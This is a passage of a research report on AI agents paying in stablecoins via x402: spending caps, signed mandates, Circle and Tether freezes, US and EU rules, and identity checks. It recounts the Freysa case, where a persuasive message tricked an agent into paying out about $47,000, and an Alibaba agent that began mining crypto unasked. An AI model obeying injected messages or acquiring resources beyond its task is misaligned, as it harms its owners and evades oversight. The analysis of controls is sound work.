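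Newer designs also limit spending by time and purpose. A Coinbase spend permission names the owner's wallet, the address that may spend, the token, the amount per period, and the start and end dates. The contract adds up the withdrawals in each period and rejects any that would push the total over the limit. A session key is a second key that the owner's wallet accepts for limited tasks until it expires. Both require wallets that are smart contracts. According to Algithami, standards such as Ethereum's ERC-4337 separate the power to authorise a payment from ownership of the key, which lets a wallet carry its own access rules.

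Only the owner's main key can raise such a limit, so neither a deceived agent nor a wallet company can do it. A thief who steals the session key can spend what remains of the allowance until it expires or the owner cancels it, but one who steals the main key can take everything. A bug in the contract's code could also make the limit worthless. *Automated spend controls for AI agent micropayments*, from the blockchain security firm Halborn, recommends limits in the wallet, the smart contract and the application, so that one failure doesn't remove them all.

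These limits are hard to apply to x402 payments. When a smart-contract wallet pays on Base, the USDC contract calls the wallet to check the signature, using the ERC-1271 standard. The call includes a hash of the message but has no separate field for the amount, and the wallet can't update its records during the call. The wallet could check the size of a single payment if the signature data included the full message, but it couldn't add that payment to a daily total. On Solana, the default x402 rules exclude many smart-contract wallets.

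A practical alternative is for the contract to limit the agent's withdrawals from the owner's main wallet but not its purchases. The agent can withdraw up to $50 a day into a small ordinary wallet, which then signs the x402 payments. Unspent money can build up in this second wallet, which has no contract limit. An agent that withdraws $50 every day for a week and spends nothing has $350 there, and a thief could take it all at once.

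### What a signed mandate adds

A spending cap doesn't record what the owner wanted to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses this with mandates, which are statements the user signs with a cryptographic key so that others can check who agreed and whether the text has been altered. The protocol launched with three kinds. An intent mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent will make later, such as a weather record for no more than $5 before Friday. A cart mandate records the exact items and price. A payment mandate shows the card network and card issuer that an agent took part.

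A card issuer can consider the mandate when deciding whether to approve a payment. A stablecoin payment has no equivalent step. Google published an extension for x402 with Coinbase and other crypto organisations, but the USDC contract still doesn't check the mandate. If the agent signs a transfer of $500 under a mandate for $5, the contract will move $500 as long as the wallet holds that much.

Only a party that reads the mandate before the money moves can enforce it. A hosted wallet could refuse to sign a payment that breaks the mandate, and a seller could refuse to deliver, though sellers have less reason to check without the threat of a chargeback. Someone also has to keep a total of the spending under an intent mandate. An agent could show the same $50 mandate to ten sellers, each of whom sees only a valid request within the limit. A hosted wallet that signs all ten payments could add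 them up, but the sellers couldn't unless they shared records.

A mandate is more useful as evidence after the purchase. An x402 signature doesn't cover the purchase itself, so an owner who wants to show that the agent bought the wrong thing needs another record of what they authorised. A mandate can serve as that record only if the owner signed it with a key the agent couldn't use, because otherwise the agent could have signed it.

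### What the caps allow

A per-request limit can allow far more spending than a daily limit that looks equally cautious. An agent that makes one ten-cent request every second spends $8,640 a day without exceeding a ten-cent per-request limit.

| Rule | Behaviour | Most the agents can spend in a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cents per request, no total | One request a second | $8,640 |
| 10 cents per request, no total | Ten requests a second | $86,400 |
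| $5 per session, with a new session whenever one runs out | One ten-cent request a second | $8,640 |
| $50 a day | One-cent requests | $50, or 5,000 requests |
| $50 a day on each of 1,000 wallets | One-cent requests | $50,000, or 5 million requests |

The per-request limit protects against one overpriced item, but only a limit on total spending protects against repeated payments. The session budget in the table doesn't limit the total either if sessions renew automatically. An agent spending ten cents a second would use up $5 in 50 seconds and go through 1,728 sessions in a day, so the budget would give no more protection than the ten-cent limit alone.

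A daily cap limits how much an agent spends but not how fast. An agent making a one-cent request every second would reach a $50 cap in about 83 minutes. Coinbase's default alerts would warn the owner at $40 and again at $47.50, about 17 minutes and four minutes before the agent reached the cap. If the owner is asleep, the cap is the only protection. If the cap resets at midnight, an agent can spend $50 just before and another $50 just after, which a rolling 24-hour window prevents.

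A daily cap of, say, $50 can protect most businesses well from an agent's mistakes, because losing that much is only a nuisance. It protects other people much less, because a cheap request can do as much harm as an expensive one. If a service charges one cent to send an email, $50 pays for 5,000 unwanted messages. Lowering the cap would help, but it would cut the agent's useful work equally.

### Losses from agents' wallets

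In November 2024 an AI agent called Freysa guarded a pool of cryptocurrency as part of a game. Its instructions told it never to release the money, and players paid a fee for each message they sent to change its mind. The 482nd message convinced the model that its function for paying money out was the one for receiving it, and the winner took 13.19 ether, worth about $47,000.

The game invited attacks, so it can't show how often agents lose money in ordinary use, but it does show why an instruction is a poor substitute for a limit. The rule against paying existed only in the model's prompt, so 481 failed attempts didn't guarantee that the next one would fail. A hosted wallet with a $50 daily cap would have blocked the transfer, however persuasive the message.

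In the second case, in March 2025, an attacker got into the control panel for AIXBT, an agent that posted about crypto on social media, and had its wallet send 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. Its operators said the attacker hadn't manipulated the AI model. Under a $50 daily cap, taking that sum would have required almost six years. But a cap that could be changed from the same control panel would probably have made no difference, because the attacker could have raised it first. Fireblocks' rule of two approvers is meant for this situation.

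Neither loss came from an x402 payment, and both involved transfers far larger than an agent's typical purchase. A loss made up of thousands of one-cent payments would be harder to notice and might never become public.

### Owners who do not want a limit

Every limit described so far works only if the agent's owner wants it. A shop owner has good reason to cap an agent that compares suppliers, because the shop bears the loss. Someone who uses agents to send spam or probe other people's computers has no such reason, and can approve every request to raise the limit or choose a wallet without one. According to the company's *Architecture*, MetaMask's modes, and so its spending limits, apply only to the wallet whose key MetaMask holds on its servers. A user can avoid those limits by bringing their own key.

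A seller can't tell from an x402 message whether the paying wallet has a spending limit, and the protocol has no field for proving that one exists. Sellers could in principle accept payments only from certain hosted wallets, but they would lose other customers and would need a reliable way to recognise those wallets. An agent that holds its own key and earns its own money may have no owner who can set a limit.

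Even a compulsory limit would apply to a wallet rather than to the person or company operating it. Creating a blockchain address is free and needs nobody's permission, so one operator can run a thousand wallets. If each had a $50 daily cap, the operator could spend $50,000 a day without exceeding any of them. A hosted wallet company could cap a customer's total spending across wallets, but it would have to know which wallets belong to that customer, and it could count only the ones it hosts. The operator could avoid that cap by opening accounts with several companies or by holding the keys without any of them.

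## Can the stablecoin issuer stop an agent by freezing its money?

A spending limit works only if the wallet's owner wants one, but Circle can block any USDC address without the owner's consent, including one whose key only the agent holds. Agents make most x402 payments in USDC. However, Circle generally waits for a legal order, which can take days, while an agent with a small wallet can spend all of it in an hour or two. A freeze works far better on a large balance that stays in one place.

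### What a freeze blocks

The USDC contract gives special powers only to addresses that Circle controls. One of them, the "blacklister", can add any other address to a list. The contract then rejects every transfer to or from the listed address, according to Circle's technical description. Circle can also pause the contract, which stops all transfers, and can replace its code.

The contract checks the list when an x402 payment settles, not when the agent signs. Once Circle lists the agent's address, any signed payments that haven't settled will fail, even if the agent has already signed messages for its whole balance. The facilitator's trial run of the transfer should fail too, so the seller would normally find out before doing any work. Changing facilitators doesn't help the agent, because every USDC payment on that blockchain goes through the same contract.

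Circle can blocklist a seller's address as well as a buyer's. This could stop every agent from paying a harmful service at that address, but Circle would have to find and blocklist any new address the seller started using.

Under Circle's access denial policy, a block covers everything an address holds, because Circle can't block individual tokens. Circle can't use a block to impose a daily cap, or to let an agent buy weather data but not bulk email. It also can't tell from the blockchain which addresses belong to agents or what they buy, so it depends on someone else to report that an agent is doing harm.

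Tether's contract for USDT, the largest stablecoin, is somewhat different. Spark's *Programmable Compliance* describes a function that lets Tether destroy the tokens at a blocked address. Tether can then issue the same number to the police or a victim. According to a guide from Eagle Virtual, another vendor, the USDT contract also checks only whether the sender is blocked, so a blocked address can still receive tokens but can't send them. If an owner tries to refill a frozen agent, a USDC transfer fails and the owner keeps the money, but a USDT transfer goes through and the owner loses the use of it.

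### Circle waits for an order and Tether often doesn't

Circle's policy is generally not to block addresses, with two exceptions. Circle may block an address when it decides that not doing so would threaten the security of USDC, for example after a theft of the keys that create new coins. It will also block an address to comply with a law or a legal order from a US court, a US agency or another government with authority over Circle. It lifts the block once that authority confirms that the order no longer applies, or once the security threat has passed.

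Circle's *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026), a statement from 10 April, defends this restraint. It argues that a company that freezes money only under legal compulsion can't do so arbitrarily or for political reasons, which protects every holder. Circle concedes that the tools for faster action exist, but argues that it lacks a law authorising their use. It asks for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that step in quickly against illicit activity. According to Fortune (2026), Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that freezing users' funds at the company's own discretion would create a "moral quandary".

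Circle probably also waits for an order because a holder could sue if it froze the wrong wallet on its own judgement, and an order gives it a defence. Gabriel Shapiro, a crypto lawyer quoted by Gizmodo (2026), wrote that he would advise Circle to wait if he were its lawyer.

Circle's contracts give it more freedom to freeze USDC than its policy suggests. According to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny* (2026), the USDC terms of use let Circle block addresses that it suspects, in its sole discretion, of a link to illegal activity. Circle therefore chooses to wait for an order, and it could change that policy without asking holders.

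Tether grants some police requests without a court order, and this difference from Circle shows in how much each has frozen. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Circle had blocked about 372 addresses holding roughly $109 million since USDC began, while Tether had blocked more than 7,268 and froze about $3.29 billion in 2023–2025 alone. USDT's greater size can't account for the gap. USDC made up about a quarter of all stablecoins by value in April, so USDT was at most about three times as large, yet Tether had blocked roughly twenty times as many addresses.

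Gizmodo reports that Tether also froze $182 million at five addresses linked to Venezuela's state oil company, and more than $500 million at the request of Turkish authorities investigating an illegal gambling ring.

### Sixteen wallets, March 2026

On 23 March 2026 Circle blocked 16 addresses in a single batch. AMLBot, which sells blockchain screening, traced many of them to online casinos, currency brokers and payment processors that handled thousands of transactions a day. None was under sanctions. Circle was obeying an order in a US civil case in New York. The court had sealed the case, so the businesses got no warning or explanation.

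One address belonged to a bridge, a smart contract that moves tokens between blockchains. The DFINITY Foundation runs this one between Ethereum and the Internet Computer, another blockchain. Thousands of people uninvolved in the lawsuit used it, and none of them could withdraw USDC to Ethereum for at least 32 hours.

AMLBot suspects that the plaintiffs' analysts used software that groups addresses by the payments between them. Many unrelated people send and receive payments through a shared bridge, so such software can wrongly link the bridge to any one of them unless someone checks by hand. The evidence is under seal, so this is a guess, but it would explain how a publicly documented contract ended up on the list.

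Circle had unfrozen the first of the 16 wallets by the evening of 25 March (The Block, *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash*, 2026). The wallet belonged to the gambling site Goated.com and held 130,966 USDC. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, reported that Circle had released five wallets by early April. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who tracks stolen crypto, called the freeze possibly "the single most incompetent freeze I have seen". He blamed Circle for leaving the decision to whichever judge signs an order instead of doing its own review.

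A freeze like this could stop an agent that no one has accused of anything. If a wallet company or payment processor pools many customers' money at one address, a block on that address stops all of those customers' agents at once.

### Drift, 1 April 2026

Nine days later, hackers drained about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on Solana, in 12 minutes. Estimates range from $270 million to $295 million, and investigators attribute the theft to North Korea. The thieves exchanged the stolen assets for USDC and moved about $232 million of it to Ethereum over roughly six hours, according to *Circle Under Fresh Pressure over Victim-Recovery Process in Stolen USDC Cases* (2026). CryptoSlate counted more than 100 transactions. On Ethereum, the thieves bought ether, which no company can freeze.

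The thieves used Circle's own service for moving USDC between blockchains, and Circle didn't block them. Joshua McCollum, who had $23,500 on Drift, sued the company in federal court in Massachusetts. DL News' *Drift degen sues Circle, alleging stablecoin giant ‘did nothing’ during $295m hack* (2026) describes his allegations that the getaway took about eight hours, that crypto commentators were tagging Circle in public posts within the first hour, and that Circle aided the thieves by letting them use its service. McCollum still has to prove this in court. His point about the service seems the strongest, because it means Circle helped move the stolen money as well as issuing the token.

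Circle followed the same rule in both cases: it froze the 16 wallets in March because it had an order, and it did not act on 1 April because it had none. A company that follows this rule will freeze a public bridge if ordered to, but will not stop a thief without an order. Critics accuse Circle of inconsistency, comparing the 16 wallets with a list ZachXBT published of 15 thefts since 2022, worth more than $420 million, in which he says Circle did little or nothing.

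Circle also lost business because of its restraint. Tether offered Drift $127.5 million to help repay its users if the platform switched from USDC to USDT.

### What prosecutors want from Circle

State prosecutors complain that Circle freezes tokens too late and won't give the money back. In July 2026, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported on a letter to US senators in which New York prosecutors objected that Circle refuses to freeze tokens without a court order, which takes far longer to get than the tokens take to move. Scott Simons, a police detective in Milwaukee County, told ICIJ that he had seen more than a dozen cases in which Circle declined a request or the order arrived too late.

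The New York letter also alleges a financial motive. Circle invests the dollars behind its tokens and keeps the interest, so it keeps earning on frozen tokens until the money is returned. ICIJ cites a figure of at least 119 million USDC frozen, on which each percentage point of interest would bring in about $1.2 million a year. That seems too little to decide the policy of a company worth $17 billion.

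A man in Walworth County, Wisconsin, lost about 381,000 USDC to someone who had courted him by text message. A county court ordered a freeze in August 2025, and Circle, which issues USDC, complied immediately. In December a judge ordered Circle to cancel the frozen tokens and issue the same number to the sheriff's office. Circle said it had no way to do this, and prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanour. Circle calls the charge meritless and disputes the court's jurisdiction.

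Tether routinely does what the Wisconsin judge asked for, and told ICIJ that it had reissued $1.1 billion. Joshua Cooper-Duckett, who traces crypto for a private firm, argues that Circle could add the function by updating its contract. Circle has instead reached a general agreement with federal prosecutors to freeze tokens permanently and issue victims new ones of the same value.

### Binance, 29 October 2026

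The largest test so far came when thieves took an estimated $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance. The analysis firm TRM Labs ranks the theft as the biggest in crypto on record (Malinga, 2026, *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*). Federal investigators again blame North Korean hackers.

This time Circle froze about $1.1 billion in USDC, after working with law enforcement. *Binance Hack* (Marquez, 2026) describes the legal steps that followed. US authorities obtained a temporary restraining order on 12 November, with the consent of Binance and Circle. On 23 November prosecutors filed a forfeiture complaint, a suit to take ownership of the money, against USDC at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains. Because Circle can't move the frozen tokens, it has offered to issue replacements to the US government if a court orders forfeiture.

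Marquez doesn't say exactly when Circle acted. Thieves were unlikely to leave $1.1 billion in a freezable token for two weeks, so Circle probably blocked the addresses well before the restraining order. If so, it acted at investigators' request, which fits Allaire's statement that Circle will freeze at the direction of "law enforcement or the courts" but fits less well with the New York prosecutors' account that Circle turned down their requests.

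Tether froze about $1.5 billion, and Binance is negotiating with it directly. Other holders asked for a court order before returning anything. On 18 November Binance announced that it had obtained one from the courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone with its own legal system. According to Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026), an AI-written digest of other outlets' reporting, the order requires 18 companies, including Circle, to keep the frozen tokens where they are.

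The court set a hearing for 1 December to decide whether the order would stand and to examine Binance's claim to the tokens. On 2 December, Thompson (2026) reported in *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* that the exchange was also using Abu Dhabi orders to pursue stolen bitcoin.

Binance estimates that companies and police had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss. If that sum includes the freezes by Circle and Tether, the two companies account for about nine-tenths of it. Freezing worked much better here than in the other two cases, but more than half of the stolen money was still neither frozen nor intercepted.

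### What US law will require

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, is the first US federal law for stablecoins. It takes effect on 18 January 2027, so it governed none of these cases. The Act imposes two relevant duties on a stablecoin issuer, both of which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN, OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) quotes:

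- The company must have the technical means, and the procedures, to "block, freeze, and reject" transactions that break federal or state law.
- It must have the technology to comply with any lawful order.

The Act defines a lawful order as one that is based on federal law, identifies the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity, and is open to review or appeal. An order from a county court acting under state law, as in Wisconsin, seems to fall outside that definition.

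Circle's policy fits well with the duty to obey orders, but it is harder to reconcile with the duty to block unlawful transactions, which does not mention orders. A thief moving stolen money is breaking the law whether or not a judge has issued an order. Regulators have finished only some of the detailed rules that determine how far a company must act on its own knowledge.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its main stablecoin rule on 21 October 2026. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) lists reserves, redemption, custody and risk management among the subjects covered. The rule applies to banks, foreign stablecoin issuers and non-bank companies under the OCC's authority, and takes effect on the same day as the GENIUS Act. The OCC left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, which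 had not been issued at that date.

That separate rule matters more to agents. In April two Treasury offices, FinCEN (financial crime) and OFAC (sanctions), proposed it in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* that an issuer would have to be able to seize, freeze or burn tokens when ordered to, and would have to carry out those orders. In June the OCC (2026) proposed a single paragraph that would bind the issuers it supervises to the Treasury rule.

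The Treasury proposal covers transfers between third parties as well as a company's dealings with its own customers. An x402 payment is usually a third-party transfer, since neither the agent nor the seller needs an account with Circle. If this version becomes final, Circle will have to be able to stop a harmful agent's payments. However, according to the law firm Sidley, stablecoin issuers wouldn't have to monitor third-party transfers or report suspicious ones.

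In August the Treasury proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges. Sanneh (2026) notes in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* that the plan raises new compliance questions for foreign stablecoins.

### How much a freeze can still stop

An agent spending a cent a second empties a $50 wallet in about 83 minutes. If Circle blocks the wallet after ten minutes, the agent has spent $6 and the freeze stops the other $44 (88%). After an hour, the freeze stops only $14 (28%). After two hours the wallet is empty, and the block can stop only money that someone sends to it later.

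The general rule needs three quantities. Let B be the balance when the misuse starts, r the rate of spending, and d the delay before the freeze takes effect. The agent spends r × d before the block, so:

share stopped = 1 − (r × d) / B, and never below zero

The share can't go below zero because an agent can't spend more than the wallet holds. The table applies the rule to a few cases. The last column uses 14 days, the time between the Binance theft and the US restraining order.

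| Balance and spending | After 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 14 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50, at 10 cents a second | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $50, at 1 cent a second | 88% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| $5,000, at 1 cent a second | 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 0% |
| $15,000, at $50 a day | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% |
| Drift: $232 million over 6 hours | 97% | 83% | 0% | 0% |

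The Drift row is calculated as if the money left at an even pace, about $39 million an hour. On that assumption, a block after the first hour, when the public warnings had begun, would have stopped about $193 million. The share stopped would be slightly higher with McCollum's figure of eight hours.

Most of the delay comes before a request reaches Circle. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it to an address, persuade the police or a lawyer to act, and get an order. In Wisconsin, Circle acted almost immediately once it had the order. No lawyer will seek an order to freeze $50, and even if Circle agreed to freeze on request, a victim of a $50 agent would have to find the address and report it within 83 minutes.

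The rule probably makes a freeze look more effective than it would be, because real spending isn't steady and an operator who expects a block can spend faster or move the remaining money. The rule also measures money, not harm. At a cent each, 600 unwanted emails would have gone out before a freeze at ten minutes.

A freeze can stop more spending when the owner refills the agent's wallet regularly. Suppose an owner adds $50 every morning for 30 days and the agent spends it by noon. A freeze on the evening of the third day is too late for the first $150 but stops the agent from spending the remaining $1,350, as long as the owner keeps using that address. The owner can create another address for free, so the wallet that funds the refills is a better target. The $15,000 in the table could be in such a wallet, and if it paid out $50 a day, 95% would still be there to freeze after a two-week wait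 for an order.

Investigators can often find the store, since the blockchain shows where each refill came from. But if the trail leads to an exchange's pooled address, blocking that address would affect all of the exchange's customers, as the DFINITY freeze affected everyone who used the bridge. Only the exchange can then single out the customer, using whatever its identity checks recorded.

### Tokens that no one can freeze

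Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can block addresses, and some stablecoins also give no one the power to block a holder. A freeze can't stop an agent that pays with one of these tokens, so B in the formula is effectively zero.

The remaining option is to put pressure on people and companies. The Abu Dhabi court can order someone to leave stolen bitcoin alone, and Thompson describes Binance sending notices of the orders through bitcoin transactions. The order has force if an exchange holds the coins or the holder fears the court. A thief who keeps the key and stays out of reach can ignore it. The same is true when an agent acts for the thief, because its software will sign whatever its operator tells it to.

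An agent that keeps its savings in another token still has to obtain USDC to buy from a seller that accepts nothing else. As long as most sellers ask for USDC, Circle's blocklist covers the last step of most purchases. But Circle has very little time to act on small purchases, because the agent needs to hold the USDC for only a few seconds.

Heavier use of freezes could weaken this hold. According to McCollum's suit, Circle's inaction attracts thieves who would otherwise avoid freezable tokens. By that reasoning, thieves would leave if Circle froze funds quickly, and some honest businesses might also leave after an experience like that of the 16 wallets. Sellers would then have more reason to accept tokens that no one can freeze. The GENIUS Act limits this shift by requiring companies that issue stablecoins under it to be able to block transfers.

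### Would a stronger power hit innocent holders?

There are serious objections to freezes that the law doesn't require. Omid Malekan, who teaches at Columbia Business School, argued after Drift that if stablecoin issuers go beyond their legal obligations, "what a single executive inside a single corporation decides is law". Lorenzo Valente of the investment firm ARK Invest warned that if social media pressure can trigger a freeze, anyone loud enough can trigger one. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes a trade-off in which control by the issuer allows a quick response but leaves users who expected a neutral token subject to a company's judgement.

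The events of March count against part of this argument, because requiring a court order didn't protect the uninvolved people hurt by the freeze, which had one. They needed someone to check what each address was before blocking it, and a quick way to get mistakes corrected. AMLBot found no established appeal process for holders whom Circle blocks under a civil order. Circle's policy reserves the right to object to an order that would threaten the stablecoin by blocking a platform's pooled funds. The bridge looks like a natural case for such an objection, but the block went ahead.

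One compromise would be for Circle to block an address on a credible report and release it after a day or two unless a court confirmed the block. On the steady-pace estimate, a block within the first hour would have saved most of the USDC that left Drift. This policy would not have helped the 16 businesses, because their freeze already had a court's backing, so the check on each address would still be necessary.

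The objection is strongest for small agents, because only automatic freezes would be fast enough to catch them. If 100 of 100,000 agshared wallets were doing harm, and monitoring software caught all 100 but also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would freeze 999 innocent wallets, about ten for every harmful one. With $50 in each wallet, a human review would often cost more than the money at stake, and many of the innocent owners would probably abandon their wallets and open new ones, as the operators of the harmful ones would.

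## What do identity checks at the entry to crypto catch when agents can earn their own money?

Circle can freeze an address without knowing whose it is, but prosecutors need a person to charge. To identify that person, investigators usually need a company that once checked the person's documents, often an on-ramp, which is a service that turns ordinary money into crypto. Most agents depend on an on-ramp because somebody has to buy the first USDC for the agent's wallet. An agent that earns stablecoins may not need one, and then perhaps no company knows who set it up.

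### What an on-ramp has to check

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets anti-money-laundering standards that countries turn into law. Its crypto standard covers companies that exchange, transfer or store crypto for other people, which it calls virtual asset service providers (service providers). According to FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), service providers need a licence or registration. They must identify their customers, screen them against sanctions lists, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The same duties apply at an off-ramp, which turns crypto back into ordinary money.

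Identity checks apply to people and companies, so an AI agent's owner normally passes the check and then funds the agent. The general duties don't require an exchange to ask whether software will spend the money. Singapore comes closer than most jurisdictions, because it expects providers to understand the purpose of a transfer to a self-custodied wallet and to verify that the customer owns the wallet. Customers often prove ownership by signing a message with the wallet's key, but an agent can sign just as easily, so the signature doesn't show whether a person or an agent controls the wallet.

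An on-ramp can also identify the wrong person. In its July update, FATF (2026) described fraudsters using invented profiles and deepfake video interviews and urged supervisors to look at companies' defences against false identities.

US law puts its duties in much the same place. In 2013 the Treasury's FinCEN classed "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not "users". The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of regulators adapting to crypto. Someone who buys USDC for an agent to spend is presumably a user, with no duty to identify the sellers that the agent pays.

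The rule that FinCEN and OFAC proposed in April 2026 for stablecoin issuers would leave most of this unchanged. According to Morrison Foerster, its customer checks would generally cover only the "primary market", meaning people and companies that deal directly with the issuer, and an agent that receives USDC from another agent doesn't do that. Sidley points out that the proposal also leaves out the GENIUS Act's separate customer identification requirements. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the final rule would take effect 12 months after the agencies issue it. If they issued it on 18 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect, it would bind companies only from January 2028.

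### When names travel with the money

When a customer sends crypto out of an exchange, FATF's "travel rule" also requires service providers to obtain, keep and pass on details of the sender and the recipient. The receiving company then knows who is paying its customer, and the police can ask either company for the record.

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1113* (2023) puts the travel rule into EU law. It has applied since 30 December 2024, according to CryptoSlate (2026). Under the text reproduced by Better Regulation, a database of financial rules, a transfer must be accompanied by the sender's name, blockchain address and account number, along with further details such as a home address and official identity document number.

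If the recipient is a self-custodied wallet, there is no company to send these details to. The exchange must still collect them, usually from its own customer, according to a European Parliament summary. In principle it doesn't have to verify who uses the wallet. Above €1,000, the European Union text requires it to take "adequate measures" to assess whether the customer owns or controls the address.

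A $50 top-up for an agent is far below the €1,000 threshold for verifying who controls a wallet, so for most agents' wallets, the exchange's only record of who controls them may be what the customer typed into a form. The European Commission had until 1 July 2026 to report on the risks of self-custodied addresses.

Many countries have passed the travel rule into law but not yet acted on it. Of the 109 that answered FATF's question in 2026, 91 (83%) had passed a law, up from 73% the year before. But 55 of those 91 had never issued a finding or taken any other supervisory action over it. The other 36, a third of all that answered, had some record of applying the law. FATF suggests that many of the laws are new, so that share may rise.

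Licensing has a similar gap, since only 76 of 130 countries had licensed or registered a service provider. FATF also describes offshore companies that loosen their identity checks to attract customers in stricter countries. A thorough check in Paris therefore doesn't show that every USDC holder has passed one.

### Where the duties stop

FATF's duties apply to intermediaries, so a transfer between two self-custodied wallets (FATF calls them "unhosted") generally falls outside them. Sanctions still apply, because they bind individuals too. FATF also doesn't count a company that supplies the software for a self-custodied wallet as a service provider, unless it exchanges or transfers crypto for its users.

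Nobody has a duty to report a suspicious transfer between two self-custodied wallets. A bank that notices odd payments on an account must tell the authorities, but when one agent pays another this way, there may be no bank or exchange involved.

FATF asks countries to watch whether people start buying goods and services with stablecoins without ever using an on-ramp or off-ramp. Payments between agents could easily become an example, but few countries could tell if they did. In the 2026 survey, 58 of the 66 countries that rated wallet-to-wallet transfers called them high risk, yet only 31 of 133 collected and assessed data on them.

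Some service providers cap how much a customer can send to a self-custodied wallet, and some check the wallet's history with software that traces blockchain payments. Some countries refuse to license platforms that allow any transfers to such wallets. Each of these measures can limit how much money an agent receives from its owner, but none applies to payments that come from the self-custodied wallets of the agent's own customers.

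### One check, ten thousand payments

Suppose a shop owner buys 100 USDC on an exchange and sends it to an agent's self-custodied wallet. The agent spends it on weather records from a second agent, at one cent each, and the second agent uses the money to pay for its server. The table shows who has to identify whom.

| Step | Company with a duty to identify someone | Whom it identifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
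| The owner buys 100 USDC | The exchange | The owner |
| The owner sends it to the agent's wallet | The exchange | The owner, who also says who controls the wallet |
| The agent makes 10,000 one-cent purchases from the second agent | None under FATF's rules for wallet-to-wallet transfers, though a facilitator may screen the addresses | Nobody |
| The second agent pays a hosting company in USDC | None, if the hosting company holds its own wallet | Nobody |
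| The hosting company changes the USDC into dollars | The off-ramp | The hosting company |

The exchange checked the shop owner's identity once, when the owner opened an account, and recorded one transfer out. Those two steps covered all ten thousand purchases. If the first agent misuses its money, the police can trace the USDC back to the exchange and ask for the owner's name. If the second agent is selling stolen data, the same trail leads to its customers but may never lead to whoever set it up.

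If the company that runs a hosted wallet counts as a service provider, the EU rule seems to apply to every payment it sends for a customer, including payments to a self-custodied address. The company would then need the seller's details for a one-cent purchase, and an x402 message has no field for them. It is unclear whether regulators will insist on this for tiny payments, and compliance would probably cost more than the purchase.

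An identity check is more useful after harm than before it, because it gives investigators a name, though knowing that may deter some owners. An exchange that learns of misuse can also close the owner's account and stop refills from it. But the exchange can't recall USDC that has already left, and it won't normally see what the agent bought. If the owner has accounts at other exchanges, the agent can still get money from those.

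### An agent with its own income

Wu (2026) writes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that the regulators who made the crypto rules didn't foresee software making financial transactions with no human involved. An agent with its own income is the extreme case. It needs something to sell, an address to receive payment and suppliers that accept stablecoins. The x402 specification lets anyone become a seller without approval, so the first two are easy to arrange.

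Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for such an agent to pay its own way. Its expected revenue over a period, E[R], must at least cover its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs on the right cover running the AI model, using outside tools, renting a server, paying transaction fees, and redoing failed work. Qu and colleagues mention one AI system that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. If an agent's costs were $24 a day, not counting the $0.001 it paid Coinbase's facilitator on each sale, it would need about 2,700 one-cent sales a day to break even, or about 90 sales at 27 cents, the average x402 payment.

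Those numbers don't look impossible, but there is little evidence that agents reach them. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If it cost a dollar an hour to run, the week would cost $168, leaving about $32 before any other expenses. The agent was also paid through a platform, which can close accounts.

Qu and colleagues conclude that there is "still limited evidence" of agents supporting themselves for long periods. They point to a 2025 test on freelance projects in which even leading agents completed about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure doesn't show what an agent could earn today. But it does mean that claims made in early 2026 about self-supporting agents went beyond what had been measured.

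Crypto trading is the other common proposal for how an agent could make money. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined agents sold as automatic investors and found that the vast majority didn't trade autonomously. Even for the four projects that were easiest to observe, including AIXBT, which was robbed in 2025, the researchers couldn't confirm that the software traded without a person signing the transactions. According to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*, the paper covered more than 1,900 projects, whose token holders lost a combined $191.7 million.

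The money in these projects often came from people. In November 2025, Giza, one of the services in the paper, managed about $6.9 million across 30,000 agents, or roughly $230 each, held in individual users' wallets. Many of those users probably bought their crypto on an exchange that had checked their documents, so the identity check at the on-ramp still works reasonably well for this kind of agent.

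An agent can also obtain crypto without customers. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent under development at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, that began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining means using computers to help run a blockchain in return for new coins, so the miner gets them without a purchase that an exchange could check. But the agent was running on its developers' own machines, and they discovered the mining.

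### Conway Research's Automaton

In early 2026, the company Conway Research released software meant to let an AI agent earn the money it spends. The project's public description, *Automaton*, calls it the first AI that can "earn its own existence" without needing a human.

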